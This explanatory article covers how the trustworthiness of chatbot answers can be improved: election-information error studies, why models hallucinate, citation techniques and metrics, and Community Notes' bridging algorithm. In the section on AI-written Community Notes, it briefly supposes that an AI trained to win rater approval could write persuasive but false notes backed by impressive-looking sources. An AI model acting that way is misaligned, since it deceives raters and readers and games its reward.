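# Transparency, source checking and group validation as ways to make AI answers trustworthy

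## What makes an AI answer trustworthy

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (AI models, for short), programs that learn from large amounts of text and then produce an answer word by word. They answer nearly any question in clear, confident prose, but some answers are wrong, and these usually read just like the right ones. Several remedies exist, from showing sources beside each statement to referring the reader to an official who is accountable for mistakes.

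A voter in the United States might ask a chatbot for the last day to register. The question has a definite answer, published by a public office, and a mistake can keep the voter from voting. *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by the American democracy organisation States United, explains that registration deadlines differ by state and change between election cycles, so a chatbot can easily give the wrong year's date or another state's.

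Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity, and Google's Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The testers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions to stay close to what voters type. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Error rates varied widely by product. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

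Error rates vary between tests. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports on 2,400 answers that six models gave in June 2026, covering ten states in English and Spanish. Of the English answers to ordinary voter questions, 29% were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate, and 12% were bad enough to mislead someone. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave an accurate and complete answer 89% of the time, and Meta's Muse Spark did so 61% of the time. States United found no factual errors in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google in January and February 2026, compared with error rates of 7 to 8% a few months earlier.

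These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests differed. De la Fuente and colleagues chose their ten states partly because the rules there had recently changed or were in dispute, while States United asked a fixed set of common questions about three states. Five of the six models in the June test also answered through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards of the consumer apps. None of the figures is a general error rate for chatbots. The longer-term trend is clearer. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes an early-2024 test by the news organisation Proof News in which a majority of testers rated about half of the responses inaccurate, including a claim by Meta's Llama 2 that Californians could vote by text message.

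### Why fluent answers go wrong

An AI model works from a mathematical summary of the texts it learned from, rather than looking its answer up in them. This summary gives a probability for each possible next word. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of "The sun rises in the", which a model may continue with "east" but at other times with "morning" or even "bread", because the process includes some random variation. A model learns grammar, spelling and tone very well because they repeat constantly in the training text, whereas an individual fact may appear there only once or not at all.

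OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement that a model generates. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of where hallucinations come from. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading openly available model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

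Their explanation starts from an easier task. Suppose that instead of writing statements the model only had to sort them into true and false, from an even mixture of the two, with its own probabilities as the guide. A model that sorts badly must also write badly, and the link is an inequality:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

The error rate on the left is the share of the model's output that is false. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after the first stage of training. For birthdays the middle term is small too, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Where there is no pattern to learn, the sorting is close to a coin toss, with an error rate of one half, and the model's statements are then nearly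 all false. It follows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model at this stage should get at least a fifth of birthday questions wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. A state's rule for correcting a mismatched signature on a mail ballot is more like a birthday than like spelling, because there is little pattern from which to learn it.

After this first stage, developers train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests for the errors that remain. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would score a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know", so it should always guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise its expected score only when it was more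 likely right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues want the existing tests rescored so that they stop penalizing uncertainty. They think that adding a few special tests for hallucination would do little while most other tests still reward guessing.

Developers often train models on the preferences of human raters, who, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), tend to prefer a confident and fluent answer to a hedged one. The model then learns to sound sure. How much models can improve is disputed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses both a 2024 proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input and evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. These findings are compatible, since a model that must sometimes be wrong could still indicate when an answer is likely to be wrong.

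Models invent sources through the same process. References follow a regular form (names, a title, an institution, a year), so a model can produce a convincing one without having the specific facts. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, university and year, and none of the titles or years was correct. Carson and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of chatbots in which 30% to 90% of the generated references to scientific papers contained errors, and some of the papers did not exist.

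The AI's answer about the voter's deadline can also be wrong because it is out of date. A model learns from text that stops at some date, its knowledge cutoff, and a rule it learned correctly may have changed since then. In the June test, about 6% of answers were outdated and about 6% were wrong for other reasons.

### What searching adds

Retrieval is the usual remedy for a model's outdated knowledge. Before the model answers, the system turns the question into one or more search queries and adds passages from the pages it finds to the model's input, along with the question. The model still writes its answer one word at a time by the same process, but it now draws on those passages and often adds links.

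Web search helps a good deal. Only about a third of the June answers that cited nothing were complete, and de la Fuente and colleagues think this is probably because the model had not searched. But a model may not search, may find an old page, or may misread the right one. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 started a web search for 95% of a set of questions about the midterms. In the June test, which used different questions and had search switched on, the same model gave an accurate and complete answer 64% of the time.

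For example, a temporary law gave Arizona voters five *calendar* days after the 2026 election to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot. When asked about this deadline, five of the six models at least once gave the older rule of five *business* days, which could make a voter two days late. Because so many models made the same mistake, de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that up-to-date information was hard to find online, rather than that each model failed on its own.

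### Trust and trustworthiness

An AI answer is trustworthy if it is likely enough to be right for the use someone will make of it, whether or not readers trust it. A 90% chance of being right is plenty for choosing a shrub but rather poor for finding out the last day to register to vote. A correct answer can still be untrustworthy if it was a lucky guess, because the next voter who asks may get a different date.

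How much readers trust an answer can easily differ from how trustworthy it is, because they judge mostly by its fluency. Their experience with a chatbot can also mislead them. Utah asks voters to put four identifying digits on a mail ballot, but officials will still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked chatbots about that rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Nine of 36 answers to related questions about voting by mail mentioned the digits, and only four of those nine explained that a ballot without them could still be counted. A voter who had tested a chatbot with the direct question would have overestimated how reliably it explained the rule.

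A reader can accept or reject an answer, and the answer can be right or wrong, which gives four outcomes.

| | The voter accepts the date | The voter rejects the date |
|---|---|---|
| **The date is right** | Well-placed trust: the voter registers in time | Underreliance: the voter discards a correct date and has to search again, or gives up |
| **The date is wrong** | Overreliance: the voter may miss the deadline | Well-placed doubt: the voter looks further and may find the real date |

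Calibrated trust means trusting right answers and doubting wrong ones. A general rise or fall in trust does not achieve this. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 out of 100 deadlines right and readers accept all of them, including the 10 wrong ones. A warning that makes readers reject every second answer, right or wrong, would halve overreliance, because they would accept only 5 wrong dates. But they would also reject 45 correct dates and be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

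*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers. A survey in which people report more trust in a chatbot after a design change is therefore weak evidence that the change was good, unless we also know which answers they trusted.

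### Four ways to settle the deadline

A voter who gets a date from a chatbot wants to know whether to rely on it. One view is that the chatbot should show its source. If it links to the state's own page, the voter can compare the dates, and the model's reliability hardly matters. This works only if the page gives that date and the voter checks it.

A second view is that a varied group of people should judge the answer, with the most weight given to approval from people who usually disagree with one another. The reasoning is that such approval is less likely to come from a shared bias. Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X write and rate short notes that add context to posts, works this way.

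Others want the chatbot to show what it searched for, which pages it read, what it left out and who changed the answer afterwards. Someone other than the voter, perhaps a journalist or a rival developer, could then trace a wrong date to an outdated page and get the error corrected for everyone.

The fourth view is that trust should rest on proof or, failing that, on experts and people accountable for the result. A registration deadline cannot be proved like a theorem, so this view favors relying on the election office. As States United observes, that office both publishes and administers the deadline, and no other kind of source has the same legal responsibility for getting it right.

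AI companies have begun to supplement their models' answers about voting with records that people maintain. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now shows American voters deadlines from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles them with state and local officials, along with links to official pages. Richardson announced in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that Google is adding similar data to its AI search products and the Gemini app. Anthropic planned a banner on Claude's website that points to a voter service run by Democracy Works. This arrangement is sensible for deadlines, but it is harder to see who would maintain such records for most of the other things people ask.

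All four ideas are older than AI. Footnotes let readers check a historian's sources, peer review has other specialists check a manuscript before publication, and public records let anyone look up a law or court ruling and see which office is responsible for it. Carson and colleagues contrast academia, journalism and public archives, which verify facts by explicit steps that others can repeat, with AI models, which generate text without any defined threshold of certainty. A historian's footnote also normally meant that someone had consulted the book, but a chatbot can produce a correctly formatted reference to a book that doesn't exist.

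## The case for checkable sources

A reader who can check a claim does not have to trust whoever made it. For instance, a voter who checks a chatbot's answer about a deadline on the state's own page relies on the state instead of the chatbot.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) points out that without evidence, users must either accept a model's claims blindly or verify them on their own. A link makes verifying much easier, because comparing a claim with a page takes far less work than finding the page. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) required references so that raters could judge the accuracy of answers without a "difficult and subjective process of independent research".

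Readers can also check an answer claim by claim. If an answer gives the right deadline but the wrong office address, a voter who checks both can calibrate their trust by keeping the deadline and discarding the address. The voter doesn't need to know how the model works, and checking would still protect them if the next version were worse. Invented references do little harm to readers who look them up, because those readers will find no such source.

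Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, call this property verifiability, a term they take from Wikipedia's rule that sources must fully support each statement. They treat it as necessary for a trustworthy search engine, but don't claim it is sufficient. Checkable sources let readers trust the source instead of the machine, but sources can be wrong or repeat another page's mistake. Menick and colleagues found that their own system sometimes picked misleading evidence even from authoritative collections. A defender of checkable sources can answer that most people have long practice in telling an election office from an anonymous forum post, and almost none in telling a reliable AI model from an unreliable one. This defence assumes that readers open the links.

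### Early systems

The first systems of this kind set a pattern that later ones follow. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a version of GPT-3 that used text commands to search the web, follow links, scroll and quote. The software saved each quote with its page title and site, and the model then wrote its answer from the saved quotes. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred its answers to those of people using the same browser. GopherCite, which Menick and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2022, backed each answer with a word-for-word quote and could decline to answer. Raters found 80% of its answers to one set of factual questions both plausible and supported. This rose to 90% when it skipped the one-third of questions on which it was least confident. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, the first reproducible test to score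 a system's citations automatically.

### How an answer with citations is made

The process starts with a search. GopherCite sent the user's question to Google, while WebGPT wrote its own queries and could try again after a poor result. A model cannot cite a page that the search missed, so the later steps depend on this one.

Web pages are long, so the system then usually cuts them into pieces, ranks the pieces by how well they match the question, and keeps as many as the model's input can hold. Gao and colleagues used 100-word pieces and could safely fit about five into the version of ChatGPT they tested. For one set of questions, the five best-ranked pieces contained only 57% of the answers the test was looking for. Later models accept much longer inputs, but the system still has to choose what to include.

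The system then numbers the passages, places them beside the question and adds an instruction to cite them. As the model writes its answer, it can put a passage number in brackets after a statement, producing this marker by the same process as every other word. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied the decision to cite in a small Llama model by measuring how strongly the model favored an opening bracket over a full stop after giving the answer. Nothing in this step forces the model to pick the right number, or to cite at all.

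Finally, ordinary software looks up which page each number stands for and turns the marker into a link. If the address comes from the search results, the link leads to a page that the search found. Google offers developers a version of this in which each answer comes with the queries the model ran and a list of annotations. Each annotation gives the start and end positions of a stretch of text and the address of its source.

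### Citing while writing, or afterwards

A system can also write the whole answer first and look for sources later. It splits the text into statements, searches for a passage that matches each one, and attaches what it finds. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on text with evidence. Of the 126 that used outside sources, 58% retrieved them before writing and 18% afterwards. In another 20%, the user supplied the documents, and in 4% the model triggered searches while writing.

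*C$^2$-Cite* (2026) describes citing while writing as efficient, because it takes a single pass, but dependent on how well the model follows the required format. Adding citations afterwards takes more computation but works even with models not trained to cite.

The evidence is mixed on whether models give better citations when they cite as they write or when citations are added afterwards. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions without any passages, then attached the closest matching passage to each statement. The answers were nearly as accurate as those written from passages, but the citations fully supported only 27% of the statements, compared with 74% when the model was given the passages and cited as it wrote. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*. They tested four methods of each kind on four datasets,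 and human checkers found every claim properly supported in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards, compared with 69% of those with citations added during writing.

These two results come from different methods. Gao and colleagues attached the nearest passage without checking it, whereas Saxena and colleagues' most advanced method searched for evidence, attached it and then verified it. Saxena and colleagues' results also varied with the task. On a dataset of short factual claims, citing while writing scored 94% for correct citations but included only 27% of the sources it should have. Citing afterwards scored 75% and 74% on the same measures. Nearly all of their methods ran on one fairly small model, so the exact gaps may not carry over to larger ones. Their firmest finding is that retrieval brought the largest gains, both for citing while writing and for citing afterwards. On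 the short claims, it raised the citation score of the model that cited while writing from 27% to 77%.

### When a source supports a statement

Researchers usually measure support using the definition in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). It applies to a statement *s*, understood as of a time *t*, and a set of passages *P* that the system supplies with it. The statement is "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

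In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers that he was 25. Nobody can test "he was 25 years old" by itself, so the checker first rewrites it in context as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released." The cited passage gives his birth date, February 25, 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. His age isn't in the passage, but the statement passes because a listener can work it out. Whether a statement is true can also depend on when it is made, as with "Registration closes next Monday" or "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which was false in 2010 and is true now.

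The definition leaves some room for judgment. For example, the passage might list the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the answer might give 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is right, but a checker must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of the definition. If a chatbot gives Arizona's old rule of five business days for fixing a ballot signature and cites an old page that says so, the statement is attributable to its source, but a voter who follows it may miss the deadline. They suggest judging the source's quality separately. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) similarly splits checking into three parts: whether a claim has a citation, whether the cited source supports it, and whether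 it was the right source to rely on when several disagree.

### Precision and recall

Liu and colleagues turned this idea of support into two measures. Recall concerns the claims, and precision concerns the citations:

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support ÷ all claims about the world

citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

A citation that supports only part of a claim normally adds nothing to precision. It does count if no single citation fully supports the claim and it is one of several that together do. Liu and colleagues count every statement about the world, however obvious, because what is obvious to one reader may be new to another.

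Suppose a chatbot answers a question about registering to vote with ten claims and eight citations.

| Claims | Citations | What the cited pages contain | Supported claims | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 4, one each | The whole claim, in each case | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | The date, but not the 5 p.m. cutoff in the claim | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | Another state's rule | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | The online rule on one page, the postal rule on the other; the claim states both | 1 | 2 |
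| 8 to 10 | none | | 0 | 0 |
| **Total: 10** | **8** | | **5** | **6** |

Recall is 5 ÷ 10, or 50%, and precision is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. Their harmonic mean, a common way to combine them, is 2 × (precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall), or 60% here. A voter who clicks a link in this answer will usually find something useful, but half of the claims lack full support.

Evaluating a system requires both measures because a system can easily inflate one of them. If it cited every page on the internet after every sentence, its recall would be high and its precision very low. Even together, the two measures are a poor guide to whether an answer is useful. When Gao and colleagues returned the top search result word for word and cited it as its own source, the citation scores were nearly perfect but the answer was poor. They therefore also score fluency and correctness.

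Averages can also hide the claim that matters most. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, was in a coma. The answer cites three documents for the title, which the user already knew, and none for the duration, "three months".

### From whole pages to exact quotes

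A link to a long page can be correct and still take a lot of work to check, because the relevant detail, such as a deadline, may be in the ninth paragraph or in an attached PDF. Developers have therefore tried to point readers to smaller pieces of text. Schreieder and colleagues found that 43% of the studies they surveyed cited whole documents, 40% cited paragraphs, 12% cited sentences, and 2% cited single words or parts of words.

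Gao and colleagues chose 100-word passages partly because people can verify them more easily than whole web pages. Anthropic offers developers a feature that uses even smaller units. It splits the supplied documents into sentences before the model receives them, so the answer can cite the exact sentences behind a claim.

A reader given a verbatim quote may not need to open the source. But a model that writes out a quote can change a word, and changing "calendar" or "business" would mislead the reader badly. Developers can prevent this in three ways. They can let the model write the quote and have software search for the same string in the source. They can restrict the model while it is quoting, as GopherCite did, so that it can only produce words that continue an exact passage from a retrieved document. Or they can have the model only indicate which passage it means and have software copy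 the text. The developer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with describing a pattern of this kind under the name Deterministic Quoting. Anthropic's *Citations* documentation says that its software extracts the quoted text, and guarantees that each citation points to a real place in the supplied documents.

These guarantees cover the wording and location of the quote, but a reader or another model still has to judge whether the quote is enough to establish the claim.

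### Verbatim quotes for clinical claims

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well current models manage the whole task in medicine, where staff rarely have time to open a guideline and find the right line. The study used four American guidelines, on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. An AI model wrote 222 questions from 74 of their subsections, in three styles: looking up a fact, deciding what to do for a described patient, and explaining a choice to a patient.

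For each question, one model picked the relevant sections, and all fourteen tested models received the same ones. Each was instructed to answer in two or three short sentences, with a short word-for-word quote after every clinical claim. Each claim then went through three tests.

1. Does the claim have a citation? Software assigned each citation to the claim just before it.
2. Does the quote appear in the cited section? Software looked for an exact match, but forgave differences in capitals, spacing and symbols, and allowed an ellipsis in the middle.
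3. Does the quote establish the whole claim? An AI judge saw only the question, the claim and its quotes, and chose between full support, partial support, no support and contradiction.

The table shows, for eight of the models, the share of all claims that remained after each test. The last column adds partly supported claims whose missing evidence the judge found in the sections the model had received.

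| Model | Has a citation | Has a matching quote | Quotes fully support it | Fully supported with evidence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5% | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
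| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Copying quotes is a nearly solved problem for the larger models. Eleven of the fourteen models tested attached a matching quote to at least 90% of their claims, and every quote from Claude Opus 5 passed the second test. The other three, all small models, left out citations, grouped them at the end of the answer or changed the wording of quotes.

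Most of the larger models' failures came at the third test, and nearly all of those were cases of partial support. Of the 645 Claude Opus 5 claims with a matching quote, the quotes fully supported 244, partly supported 399 and did not support 2. Usually the claim contained a detail that the quote lacked. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended 81 mg of aspirin a day to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, "started from 12 weeks' gestation". The quote confirmed the dose and purpose but not when to start. Less often, a claim overstated a recommendation or extended it to patients the guideline did not cover.

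Long sentences explain part of the gap between models, since a longer claim has more details to support. Claude Opus 5 wrote many more sentences of 35 words or more than GPT-5.4 did. But even for claims under 25 words, its quotes fully supported the claim only 59% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-5.4.

When the judge searched the sections that Claude Opus 5 had received, the share of fully supported claims rose from 37% to 85%. Most of the model's claims therefore had a basis in the guidelines, but it had quoted too little of the text to support them. This was partly due to the wording of the instructions. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a quote that supported every point of the claim, instead of a short quote, the rate of full support among quoted claims rose by 11 percentage points on average. The share of all claims that were fully supported reached 54% for Claude Opus 5 and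 89% for GPT-5 mini. Quotes were about a quarter longer across all the models.

The percentages depend somewhat on the AI judge. Two of the researchers labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotes by hand and agreed with the judge on 91% and 89% of them. In every disagreement, the human was more lenient. A different AI judge was stricter and lowered GPT-5 mini's rate of full support among quoted claims from 79% to 66%, but the broad gap between the models remained. The test conditions were also favorable, because the guidelines were known to contain the answers. Zhang and colleagues also stress that a fully supported claim may not be good medical advice, since a guideline can be out of date.

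A partial quote is a fairly mild problem for the view that readers should check for themselves. A nurse who reads the aspirin quote can see that it does not mention week 12 and can open the guideline, though one who only notices that there is a quote may assume it covers everything.

### Support and faithfulness

The discussion so far has covered citation support, which is whether the cited source contains the claim. Citation faithfulness is whether the model used that source to produce the claim, rather than attaching the citation afterwards to something it would have written anyway.

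Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about the capital of Germany. The search returns one document stating that the capital is Berlin and another praising Berlin's night life. Any current model can answer this from its training alone. If it does so and then cites the first document because it matches the answer, the document supports the answer but the citation is not faithful. If the model cites the second because it contains the word "Berlin", the document does not support the answer and the citation is still not faithful.

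The reverse can happen too. A model might take its answer about Arizona ballots from the state's current page but turn "five calendar days" into "five business days" on the way. The page really was where the answer came from, yet it does not say what the answer says. (Wallat and colleagues' formal definition of a faithful citation also requires support, so they would not call this one faithful, but their diagram shows it as a separate case.)

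A reader cannot tell a faithful citation from an unfaithful one with the same support, because the text on the screen is identical. The difference may not matter to the reader, since the basic case for checkable sources requires only that the source support the answer. A voter who opens the state's page and finds the deadline has what they need, however the model produced its answer.

Faithfulness matters more when the reader cannot fully judge the source or does not look at it. Van Dort and Heuss give the example of a medical system that recalls a drug interaction from its training and then cites a document that happens to confirm it. The citation is correct, but it suggests that the system worked from the document, so a user might reasonably expect the next answer to come from a document too. Looking for a source after writing the answer can also lead the system to select an outdated one.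 Suppose a voting rule changed last month, and the search returns one new page and three old ones. A model that works from the pages might detect the conflict, but one that writes the old rule from its training and then searches for a match will find one, and a voter who follows the link will see the outdated rule confirmed.

Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is written for high-stakes uses such as medicine and law, because this covers more claims. But Wallat and colleagues class such citations as unfaithful by design, since the model finishes the answer before the sources are attached. The wider coverage is probably more useful to someone who will read every source. Someone who wants to know why the system gave that answer, perhaps to find out how a wrong date got in, needs citations that were there from the start.

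## The case for approval by a varied group of people

A link to a source protects only the readers who open it. A group of people could instead check a claim on everyone's behalf, but a like-minded group might approve a claim that suits them whether or not it is true. Approval is therefore better evidence when it comes from people the claim does not suit.

Community Notes, which began on Twitter (now X) in January 2021, is the largest system built on this idea. Volunteer contributors write and rate the notes, and X promises to show a note publicly "if enough contributors from different points of view" rate it as helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar rule for its own version, and YouTube and TikTok have tried comparable features. If a post gives the wrong voter registration deadline, a note can give the right date and link to the election office. Everyone who sees the post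 then sees the correction, including people who would never have looked for one.

### Machines write and people decide

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed letting AI models as well as people write notes in this system. All notes would enter the same pool, and only people would rate them. Three of the nine authors worked on Community Notes at X, which soon adopted the plan.

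Professional fact-checking is often slow, covers few claims and lacks the trust of large parts of the public. An AI model can search, compare sources and draft a note much faster than a person, so it could cover many more posts. But if a company's AI model also decided which notes to show, people who distrusted the company would have no more reason to accept its verdicts than those of a professional fact-checker. Li and colleagues argue that people's trust in Community Notes depends much more on who evaluates the notes than on who drafts them. On this view, a reader doesn't need to trust the AI writer, just as a reader who checks a source doesn't need to trust the chatbot that cited it.

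People would also keep writing. Li and colleagues expect them to do better than AI models on breaking news, where information is scarce and changes quickly, and on niche subjects that a few contributors know well. People can write about topics that AI writers overlook, which would help reveal the AI writers' biases.

The proposal identifies several risks. An AI model trained to win approval may learn to write notes that are persuasive, neutral in tone and false. It could also assemble an impressive set of sources for nearly any claim, making errors harder for raters to spot. Large numbers of AI notes could exhaust the volunteers who rate them, and people may stop writing notes if AI nearly always writes one first. One suggested safeguard is to have two AI models debate a note, one attacking its sources and logic and the other defending them, before human raters decide whether to approve it.

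### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

A contributor can rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. Simply averaging these numbers would let the larger or more active side decide which notes appear. The bridging algorithm instead tries to predict every rating from four parts:

predicted rating = general average + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint factor × note's viewpoint factor)

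The general average reflects how readily contributors as a whole rate notes as helpful. The rater term is higher for more generous raters. The viewpoint factors place each rater and each note on a line with zero in the middle. The product of a rater's factor and a note's factor raises the predicted rating if the two are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The note term is the approval that the other parts can't explain, and it serves as the note's helpfulness score.

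The software works out who is on which side from the ratings alone, because people who rate the same notes alike end up close together on the line. As Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) explain in *Two Fault Lines*, services that recommend films or goods use the same kind of formula, but they use the viewpoint product to find items close to a person's own tastes. Community Notes sets that part of the approval aside and judges the note by the rest.

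The software chooses the values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. It also adds a penalty for large values, so that a few ratings cannot produce an extreme score. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), this penalty is five times as heavy for the note and rater terms (0.15) as for the viewpoint factors (0.03). When shared viewpoint and real helpfulness could both explain a note's approval, the software therefore tends to attribute the approval to viewpoint.

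To appear publicly, a note needs a note term of at least 0.40, a viewpoint factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and a pass on some further checks. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as not helpful if its note term is −0.08 or lower. Notes between these two levels keep the label "needs more ratings". X recalculates the scores every hour, and a note's status can change until the note is two weeks old. X has also added other scoring methods to this core formula. One of them, in use since November 2025, can publish notes with fewer ratings after an initial assessment by the core method.

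### Two notes with the same number of votes

Suppose the same 50 people rate two notes. Forty are in one camp, with a viewpoint factor of +1, and ten are in the other, with a factor of −1. Assume also that the general average is 0.2 and every rater term is zero. Each note gets 40 "helpful" ratings and 10 "not helpful" ones, so a plain vote count would score them equally. But everyone in the larger camp rates Note A helpful and everyone in the smaller camp rates it not helpful, while 80% of each camp rates Note B helpful.

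For Note A, the larger camp's ratings are 0.8 above the general average (1 − 0.2) and the smaller camp's are 0.2 below it (0 − 0.2). Call the note term *n* and the note's viewpoint factor *f*. Since the raters' own factors are +1 and −1, the best fit before any penalty solves two equations:

*n* + *f* = 0.8

*n* − *f* = −0.2

Adding them gives *n* = 0.3, so *f* = 0.5. For Note B, the average rating in each camp is 0.8, which is 0.6 above the general average. Both equations are therefore set equal to 0.6, which gives *n* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.

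The penalties change these values somewhat. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on the note term has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings with no helpfulness beyond what the other terms predict. The penalty on the viewpoint factor is a fifth as strong, so it has the same effect as about 1.8 such ratings.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the larger camp | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
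| "Helpful" ratings from the smaller camp | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| All "helpful" ratings | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Note term before penalties | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Note term after penalties | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Viewpoint factor after penalties | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Result | Fails both thresholds | Passes both thresholds |

Note A would still fail if more people from the larger camp supported it. The viewpoint factor already predicts their approval, so the extra approval would barely raise the note term.

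Because of the penalty, a note also needs enough ratings to reach the threshold. If Note B had only 10 ratings, five from each camp and with the same 80% approval, its note term would be about 0.32 and X would not show it. With 20 such ratings, it would reach 0.41 and pass. This protects readers from notes that only a handful of people liked, but it also holds back good notes on posts that few contributors see. Laprevotte reran the core formula and found 529,847 undecided notes that passed every check except the 0.40 threshold. About a third of them would have reached it if they had kept receiving ratings like those they already had.

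A "helpful" rating can even move a note further from publication. Suppose the formula predicts a rating of 0.7 from the rater's generosity and viewpoint, before it considers the note term. A rating of 1 then adds only 0.3 of unexplained approval, less than the average of 0.40 that the note needs. This makes some sense, because predictable approval is weak evidence, but raters probably don't expect it.

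### Which disagreements count

Andreou and Sirivianos tested the formula on X's public data. In an early version of their work, they compared notes that X had published with notes it had labelled not helpful. The published note had the higher note term in about 99% of pairs containing one note from each group. The simple formula therefore accounts for much of what the full system does, although it separated published notes less clearly from all the others.

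They then refitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings and gave each rater and note a position on two lines instead of one. The first line matched left and right in politics. They interpret the second, which was largely independent of the first, as trust in institutions such as public health agencies, official statistics and mainstream news. Adding the second line improved predictions of ratings left out of the fitting, while a third line added little.

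X's system places raters on only one line, so it cannot detect agreement between people who differ along the second. Two left-wing raters may disagree about nearly everything a health agency publishes. If both find the same note helpful, they have bridged a real disagreement, but the system counts them as two people from the same camp.

The second line also seems to affect which notes appear. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those nearest the middle of the second line and 11.7% of those furthest from it. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should have published them. Requiring agreement across this line could keep accurate notes from readers, though a strict believer in bridging might say that a note liked only by people who trust institutions has failed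 to bridge anything. For example, a correct note about a registration deadline usually has to rely on the election office. If people who distrust officials reject it for that reason, the rule will keep it from everyone else.

The formula also cannot remove a bias that both camps share, such as raters' preference for confident, fluent answers, which probably does not divide people by politics. Political variety would not help much with the mistake about Arizona's ballot signatures either, because raters from both camps could miss that the answer had "business days" instead of "calendar days" unless at least some of them opened the state's page.

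### Training AI models on the community's ratings

A post on X stays up while people rate a note about it. A chatbot writes a new answer for one person, usually in private, so a varied group cannot judge the answer before that person reads it. The group's judgments can still influence the answer if developers train the model on them.

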